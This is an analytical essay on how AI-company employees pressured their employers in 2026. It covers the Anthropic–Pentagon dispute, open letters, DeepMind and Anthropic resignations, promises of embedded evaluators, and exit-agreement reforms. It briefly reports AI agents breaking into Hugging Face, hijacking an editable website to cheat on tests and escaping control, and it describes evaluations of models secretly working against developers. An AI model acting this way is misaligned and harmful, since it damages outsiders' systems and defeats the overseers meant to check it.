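Anthropic was willing to do some military work. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

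The law allows more surveillance than most people would expect, so a promise to obey it would not have given Anthropic what it wanted. Legal experts told Nolan that the American government can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system analyse it, even though several laws appear to forbid mass surveillance. Each purchase may reveal little about anyone, but an AI system could combine millions of records into a detailed picture of a person's life.

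Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it didn't withdraw its limits on Claude's use. The label would stop both the military and defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, so Anthropic could lose much more than its own contract. The government had also said it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private companies' production for national defence. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February 2026 and made it formal on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

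### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The letter appeared while Anthropic was still resisting the Pentagon's demands. Its organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that each signatory worked at Google or OpenAI, but let people keep their names off the public list. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI to get them to agree to what Anthropic had refused, and the signatories accused it of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in".

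They added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This is an argument about coordination, and a simple model shows when it holds. Suppose that Google would lose D by refusing alone, but only d if OpenAI refused as well, since the Pentagon can't easily punish every good supplier at once. Signing would cost Google S in resignations and bad publicity. If q is the chance that OpenAI refuses, then a Google that cares only about money refuses when

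S > q × d + (1 − q) × D

Suppose that staff anger over a military deal would cost Google $100 million if it signed, while refusing would cost it $50 million if OpenAI also refused and $500 million if OpenAI signed (all invented figures). Google would then have to be about 89% sure that OpenAI would refuse before refusing itself. A letter signed by employees of both companies can make Google's managers more confident of this by showing them that OpenAI's staff would resist a deal too. It can also raise their estimate of what signing would cost by showing how many people are upset. But if refusing would cost Google more than signing even when OpenAI also refuses, Google will sign however sure it is that OpenAI will refuse.

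The Pentagon already had another supplier, which made d larger. xAI had become one earlier that week, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Even if Google and OpenAI had stood together, the Pentagon could have punished both and used xAI's models. It would presumably have preferred to choose among the best models, so the two companies still had some bargaining power.

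The letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of Thursday 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google. It neared 1,000 after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, in a separate letter to adopt the same two limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

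A thousand people is about half a percent of the two companies' combined workforce, because Google's parent company alone employs nearly 200,000. That comparison understates the signatories' importance if many of them were AI researchers. But when 450 people had signed, about half had withheld their names, so an employer couldn't tell how many signatories would be hard to replace. The signatories also wrote that they hoped their leaders would "put aside their differences and stand together", which is much milder than the threat to quit that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

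### What OpenAI signed

At first the letter seemed to be working. On Friday, the day after the first count, Altman told OpenAI's employees in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He also told CNBC that he didn't think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. The timing is consistent with staff pressure having influenced him, but he may have wanted to support Anthropic anyway, and OpenAI gave up nothing by sending the memo.

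OpenAI then signed a deal that allowed the government "all lawful use" of its models, the kind of wording that Anthropic had refused. Some employees protested, at least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

In May, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some kind of guarantee against certain forms of domestic mass surveillance. He warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other terms might undermine the guarantee.

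The best evidence that the 2026 protests achieved anything is that OpenAI promised to renegotiate the deal after the backlash, and Altman admitted that the company had handled it badly. However, customers were protesting as well as staff, and any company that sells subscriptions would notice a boycott. The concession also seems to have been modest, since OpenAI kept the contract and didn't return to Anthropic's position.

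### What Google signed

Google took longer to decide, which gave its staff time to write another letter. In April more than 580 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents as well as senior DeepMind researchers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google can't monitor how the military uses a model on a classified network with no outside connection, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard.

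Google still signed in April. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies covered by agreements on the use of AI in classified networks. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the April letter had around a thousand signatures by then. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and planned to continue.

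Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It addresses Anthropic's two concerns only by stating that Google doesn't intend its models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and that nobody should use them for either. Experts told Nolan that this statement doesn't bind the Pentagon. Bullock added that Google must remove safety filters that block lawful uses the government wants. He saw no such term in the part of OpenAI's contract that he knew about. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

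Employees of both companies signed the same letter, but OpenAI, which faced more public anger, ended up with the stronger limits. The DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping that people had moved on after the criticism of OpenAI. Many of the researcher's colleagues didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. The difference in limits suggests that publicity mattered more than the number of signatures, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to negotiate harder.

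The secrecy of classified work will also make future protests harder. Mahr's *Rethinking participatory technology assessment in security governance* uses Maven to examine whether public participation can influence security technology, and finds that secrecy and unequal power are typical of the field. In 2018, Google's employees could object to a particular job because they knew it was analysing drone footage. In 2026, they know roughly what the contract allows but may never find out how the Pentagon uses the model, so they can't show that a promise was broken.

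### The resignations from DeepMind

Some people at Google left after the deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who worked on AI safety, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it and called the result "shameful". He resigned in June. In a July blog post, he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. If his account is right, the reassurance may have kept some of his colleagues from protesting before Google signed.

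A Google director also left in June over the Pentagon contracts. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that the director considered the decision "unavoidable". In October, Andreas Kirsch, another AI researcher, resigned from DeepMind and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and first worked on AI systems for managing electricity grids. She began to doubt the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in an internal letter she urged her colleagues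 to "stay human". Better contract terms might have kept Kirsch but probably not Liguori, who had come to think the race to deploy general-purpose AI was itself a terrible idea.

Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. There is no public sign that Google changed the contract because of these resignations. A company of its size can easily absorb a few departures over five months, even if each person was hard to replace.

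### Why Google gave way only once

The value of the contracts explains part of the difference. Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, more than 20 times the $9 million that Greene mentioned for Maven, and Google's military deals in 2026 were part of a much larger government business. But $200 million is a small sum for a company like Google, which could have given up that much to keep its researchers happy. A company that refused risked far more from the government's response than from losing the contract.

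Labour scarcity should have helped staff in 2026, because developers were paying far more for top researchers than in 2018. Laura Nolan's argument about layoffs applies mainly to ordinary engineers, whose numbers made the Maven letter large and who are now easier to replace. The researchers who are hard to replace are a much smaller group, and they had fewer places to go if they objected to military work, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. Anthropic was the obvious alternative among the leading developers, but even it objected to only two uses.

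Staff also appeared less united. More than 3,000 people signed the letter against Maven when Google was much smaller, while the April 2026 letter got around a thousand signatures. Belfield had warned in 2020 that newcomers to the field might share less of its culture and that people who favoured working with the military might become the more cohesive group. Fear and the loss of internal mailing lists could also have caused the drop in signatures, so opinions may not have changed.

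Government pressure was probably the most important difference. In 2018 Google could let a contract lapse without the Pentagon treating the whole company as a threat. In 2026 its managers could point to Anthropic and tell their employees that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. In the terms of the earlier model, suppose that being blacklisted would cost Google $1 billion a year and that replacing a researcher would cost $5 million. About 200 researchers would have to be ready to leave before refusing made financial sense, compared with 30 engineers for Maven. (Apart from Maven's $9 million, these figures are invented.)

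Reis argues that governments have little incentive to restrain powerful AI companies because those companies strengthen the state. She concludes that workers should get more attention as a source of restraint. The events of 2026 support her claim about governments but make restraint by workers look harder to achieve, since a government that wants a company's technology may punish the company for listening to its workers.

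The courts have so far left much of that pressure in place. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and some employees of OpenAI and Google had backed the company in a court filing. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

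The Washington majority's reasoning could matter more to Anthropic's rivals than the result. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the designation depends on what the company does, not why. They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that these could interfere with tasks it considered authorised. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a company that matched Anthropic's limits could face the same argument, even if many of its employees had asked for those limits.

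Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins, managers at Google and OpenAI will find it harder to cite the danger of blacklisting when employees next ask them to refuse a military use.

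## The 2026 letter and resignation that preceded promises to slow down

In July 2026, employees and managers, who had been on opposite sides in the disputes over military contracts, signed the same letter asking the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development down. Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views. On 12 September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Staff pressure may not fully explain these promises, even though they came less than a week after the resignation. AI companies had other serious problems that summer, and Amodei had been asking for something similar since June.

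### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. The signatories, all employees of AI companies, wrote that the leading developers might be close to automating AI research. They feared that AI would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Their only request was that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of this kind of development.

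One such tool would be a way to check that a rival company or country has really slowed down. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option of a pause later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

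By that evening 1,134 people had signed, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the total reached 1,324 within days. Most signatories were engineers and researchers, but the list also includes a recruiter and several salespeople.

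Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Sutskever as a signatory. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it.

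### Whether the letter was staff pressure

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the letter, which is unusual for a protest. He told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked nothing of their employers and didn't threaten to leave. No company stood to lose anything by ignoring them, so the letter doesn't meet the third of the five conditions for staff influence. It was more like an industry lobbying its government than like the letter against Project Maven.

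The share of anonymous signatures fits this reading, since people are more willing to sign publicly when their managers agree with them. About 24% of the signatories withheld their names, compared with about half at one point for "We Will Not Be Divided". Still, 267 people chose to stay anonymous on a letter that their own executives had signed.

The letter could still have helped staff indirectly. Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, wrote that he signed because it would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. An engineer who had worried alone could now look up how many of her colleagues agreed. After their companies had endorsed the letter, Amodei and Altman could hardly treat employees as cranks for worrying about the speed of AI. Coxon signed the letter.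 So did Kirsch, Liguori and O'Callahan, who all later left Google.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes one of the executives' critics, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to ordinary engineers, who don't have the power to stop, but Amodei does. The signatories answered that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

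How good that answer is depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster next year with models that escape their control, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 27%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 19%, which is well worth having even if the other two carry on. But if the danger comes from whoever first builds a system that nobody can control, and the others are only a few months behind, then one company's stopping buys the world only those few months. (The 10% is invented.)

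The signatories were mostly thinking of the second danger. The summer's incidents were closer to the first, because a company's own models attacked outsiders. Sinofsky has a point about that danger, since a developer whose agents break into other people's computers can reduce the risk by stopping them, whatever its rivals do.

Other critics asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Some suspected that the big developers wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That suspicion is hard to test, because a company would have endorsed the same letter whether it sincerely wanted rules or wanted to shut out competitors.

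### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and little known outside the field. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was among the model builders who are hardest for companies to replace. He announced his resignation on X. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces much of what he wrote, including "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private.

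He criticised both companies. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to win the race themselves.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to cut corners. Anthropic had no obvious way to satisfy him, because he wanted the whole industry to stop racing. Leike, by contrast, had wanted more computing power for a particular team, which OpenAI could have provided.

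Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. With a hypothetical $4 million grant that vested evenly over four years, with the first instalment after six months, he would have collected $500,000 by staying until November. Most people would have waited. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, and the forfeited shares make it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still had shares in OpenAI, so he could better afford the loss, but a slowdown would presumably reduce their value too.

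The posts had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had made much the same argument. The public was probably more willing to listen this time, after a summer of stories about AI agents hacking companies. Support from people who still worked at Anthropic also helped. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* reported that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, recommended Coxon's posts in a long reply.

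Forlini complained that Coxon never said what anyone should do about it. Coxon's posts did not at first propose a response, but in interviews he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

### What happened inside the companies

The best account of what happened next inside the companies is a New York Times report in The Irish Times, based on interviews with a dozen employees. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. "That's a good thing." Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six of those interviewed said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. A former OpenAI employee announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that Thursday.

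Altman addressed OpenAI's staff the same week. According to two people who attended, he said that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards.

These conversations matter more than the number of views for judging staff influence, because they show employees asking their managers for something specific. The employees asked for a pause, but the promises that followed on Saturday were mostly about evaluators.

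### The promises of 12 September

In an essay of nearly 4,000 words, Amodei wrote that companies must "slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

The first step he proposed was for companies to take in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to doing so. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that isn't enough. The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, so nobody could have caught it by testing a finished model. Other risks depend on how a company monitors its models and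 what it does when a monitor raises an alarm, which an assessor can learn only from inside the company. (Apollo is an evaluator itself and stood to gain work from the promises.)

Altman promised the same access that day. This is how the race to the top should work. OpenAI responded much faster than in 2023, when it took about three months to follow Anthropic's framework, though a promise takes far less time to write than a framework.

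### Other reasons for the promises

Coxon resigned four days before the essay. Anthropic had made a major public statement about testing AI or slowing it down roughly once a month since June, so if the timing had been random, the chance of one falling within any given four days was about one in eight. That is low enough to suspect a connection, but several other things happened in those two weeks.

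The July break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest rival explanation for the promises to slow down. Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI understood what its own models had done. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met afterwards to discuss a response, and many agreed that the industry was moving too fast. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers, two of them from the evaluator METR, spent a total of six days on site. OpenAI had thus tried something like embedded evaluation weeks before Coxon resigned. The swarm in Amodei's essay also sounds like the same incident on a larger scale.

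OpenAI launched its newest model, Astra, on 3 September, even though it admitted at the launch that it was finding its systems harder to control and monitor. Pachocki told reporters that "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" as models improve. Three days later, and two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki called for "voluntary slowdowns" until there were shared safety standards, as a column in Jewish World Review reported. Altman used nearly the same words in his staff meeting. So OpenAI's position on slowing down, at least, didn't originate with Coxon.

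News of other incidents arrived that same weekend. Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that anyone can edit and used it to cheat on tests.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed in June that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. In an essay with the same title, Amodei called for compulsory technical testing, on the model of the agency that certifies aircraft. In September, Anthropic went further by promising deeper access, which it would grant without waiting for a law.

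Legal risk probably contributed too. Members of Congress from both parties were calling for investigations, and a company that had admitted independent assessors would look better in court than one that had refused them. Fear of antitrust law may also explain why companies promised evaluators rather than a joint slowdown. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together, whereas each could invite evaluators on its own.

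Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public. Investors worry that a company's product might break into somebody else's network, and letting evaluators in is an easy way to reassure them. But investors also want growth, which gave both companies a strong reason to avoid a real slowdown. Their promise to admit evaluators and their vaguer talk of slowing down are roughly what one would expect under those pressures.

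### What Coxon probably added

Coxon's resignation seems to have affected the timing of the promises more than their content. Amodei already wanted independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief scientist was already calling for slowdowns. After 8 September both companies had to say something, because staff were asking and the public was watching. If Coxon had not resigned, Amodei might have published a similar essay in October, perhaps with a weaker commitment, and Altman would have been under less pressure to match it the same day.

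It is less clear whether competition for researchers had much to do with the promise. The person who resigned had been at Anthropic for four months, and replacing him at $5 million a year, the figure from the earlier example, would have been a minor expense for the company. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, quit around the same time and told Reuters that there was no way to oversee the models at the scale the company was training them. A wave of resignations would have been more serious. If 5% of Anthropic's 533 signatories had followed, replacing those 27 people at the same rate would have cost about $135 million a year. That is far more than a few teams of evaluators cost, so even a company that cared only about money might have made the promise to calm its staff. But $135 million a year is probably much less than a long slowdown would cost.

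The promises are consistent with companies fearing that they would lose staff, but no executive is known to have given that reason. Publicity is a simpler explanation. A resignation post with more than 150 million views puts pressure on a company through voters, senators and customers, and it would do so even if researchers were easy to replace.

### Meta, xAI and Google

If staff pressure had produced the promises, companies where more of the staff had shown concern would probably have made stronger ones. The best available measure of this concern comes from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask divided each company's signatures on the July letter by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

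| Company | Share of staff who signed (Trask, in Mowshowitz) | Position in September | Evaluators with inside access by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | Amodei promised employee-like access | METR |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | Altman promised to match it | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on narrower terms |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | Hassabis supported outside access | none announced, as far as is known |
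| xAI | apparently nobody | Musk supported outside access | none announced, as far as is known |
| Meta | not given (62 people) | Zuckerberg wanted each company to set its own pace | none announced, as far as is known |

The first three rows are in the expected order. DeepMind's share may be too high, because Trask compared signatures from all of Google with DeepMind's staff alone, and at least one signatory works for Google Cloud. But the order doesn't show that staff caused the promises. Amodei signed the letter himself, and Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI and has attracted others like them for years. A company with such leaders and staff would probably have more signatories and also promise more.

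xAI doesn't fit. Mowshowitz noticed that its employees were conspicuously missing from the letter, yet Musk backed outside access almost immediately. He has warned about AI for years and needed no staff letter to convince him. He also risked little by agreeing, since supporting an idea is less binding than promising to carry it out.

Some of Meta's most senior researchers signed the letter, including a vice president of AI research, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. On the day it came out, Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". In September he still rejected coordination, arguing that companies already have a strong incentive to prevent harm because they are liable for it. If scarce researchers could easily push a company towards caution, Zhao should have had some effect, given how much Meta had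 paid to assemble his team. But signing a letter to the government isn't the same as threatening to quit, and what Zhao said to Zuckerberg in private isn't publicly known.

Meta agreed to outside scrutiny soon afterwards, at the government's invitation. At the end of September, within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The accord includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary and requires less than employee-like access. Meta's own researchers apparently had not persuaded Zuckerberg to promise anything similar.

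### The evaluators at Anthropic

About a month after the essay, Anthropic began to deliver on what it had promised. On 15 October it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Among other conditions, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

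METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the company was extending a relationship that worked. That makes the change smaller than it sounds but also more credible, since METR knows where to look. The main test will be whether METR's first report under the new arrangement contains anything Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet.

### The evaluators at OpenAI

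OpenAI signed its agreements with four groups on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise. Apollo Research examines whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR looks at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce checks what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, but its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

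Apollo's terms are the clearest. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, spending about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four groups were good choices and was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily.

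Even so, he concluded that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with them. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

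Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. By her reading, only two of the four groups may talk to employees. An employee without Slack who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to do her job. The restrictions also weaken staff influence, because a worried engineer can't quietly tell an assessor where to look. After the dismissals at OpenAI in October, she may be reluctant to ask for permission.

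OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the access over time. It said assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The arrangement is reasonable for a first attempt, and some of its limits protect secrets that any company would guard. But Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period. Mother Jones, the harshest critic, has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

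OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House Accord when it explained the agreements, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's promise. If the accord was the real reason, OpenAI was satisfying the government more than its staff or Anthropic. California sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit probably had little to do with the agreements, since negotiating with four organisations takes weeks, but it gave OpenAI another reason to publicise them.

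### Whether anyone slowed down

No developer is known to have slowed its work because of the September promises. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026, but at least the summer pauses came before the promises and had another cause. Mowshowitz wrote in July that, by Altman's account, OpenAI had partly halted work after the Hugging Face break-in. The day after Coxon left, PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that both companies had paused some evaluations after the summer's incidents.

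The promises alone could hardly have slowed anyone. Embedded evaluators write reports, and none of the public terms lets them stop a training run or delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A damning report could still lead to a delay through public pressure or a lawsuit. Apollo's four months had barely begun by early December, so it is too soon to know whether that will happen.

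Altman had told his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, so he could keep his word without slowing down as long as any of them kept going. Meta had already declined to coordinate. Anthropic, whose chief executive had written that companies must slow down, went public in November. That month, Boise State Public Radio mentioned a recent report that the company was using AI to significantly speed up development of its models.

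## Confidentiality agreements, dismissals and the cost of speaking out

When Coxon said publicly that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, he still owned shares in OpenAI. Under the exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024, he could have lost those shares for saying so. An employer can stop pressure from staff before it reaches the public or a rival by getting people to sign away their right to criticise it, limiting what they may tell outsiders, or dismissing them, which may also frighten their colleagues.

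### OpenAI's exit agreements

Many companies offer departing employees severance pay in return for signing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI instead made departing employees sign one to keep pay they had already earned. Its staff held units that entitled them to a share of future profits and vested over several years, much like ordinary shares. The exit papers contained a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI and forbade employees to reveal that the promise existed. OpenAI could cancel the vested units of anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement.

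In the earlier comparison of two employers, a researcher who moved lost E, her unvested equity. OpenAI's terms also put her vested equity at risk. Even if all her equity had vested, she could leave without losing money only if she never criticised the company again.

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

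The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement promise, unless the promise was mutual, but they still had to keep the company's trade secrets. In June it said that former employees could sell their units on the same terms as current employees. OpenAI was a private company, so its units were hard to cash in unless it let the holder take part in a sale.

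### Why OpenAI gave way

OpenAI reversed a policy within a week of its becoming public, which strongly suggests that the pressure worked. Altman responded directly to the Vox report, but said the company had already been rewriting its exit papers for about a month. If that is true, the report sped up a change that was already coming, though it is very unlikely that OpenAI would otherwise have written to everyone who had left.

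It is less clear how much of the pressure came from staff. Piper's story relied on Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked documents, but Sayidali and her co-authors credit the media coverage with making OpenAI back down. The terms were also legally doubtful. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could illegally discourage people from reporting to the commission.

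Current OpenAI employees had a strong reason to object to the terms even if they never thought about safety, because any of them might leave one day and lose money they had counted as their own. Staff disagree about whether to delay a model, but hardly any would defend a threat to their own savings. Recruits would have noticed too, since a pay package worth millions is less attractive if the employer can cancel it later.

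The concession cost OpenAI almost no money, because by its own account it had never cancelled anyone's units. But OpenAI did give up some control over its critics, and that change seems to have lasted. Several people have since left and criticised the company publicly, and none is known to have lost vested equity for it.

The change may also have spread to OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on LessWrong that some of the company's agreements with departing staff had included non-disparagement terms. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic, though known for its concern with safety, began removing the terms nine days after OpenAI's letter, probably in response to the scandal there.

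### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to share it. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

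Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. They signed less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity, so current staff apparently feared other consequences as well.

The signatories asked the companies to accept four principles. Some of what they wanted has since become company policy or law.

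| Request | Company policy since then | Law since then |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay | OpenAI had dropped its terms in May 2024; Anthropic followed | California bars rules that stop certain staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities |
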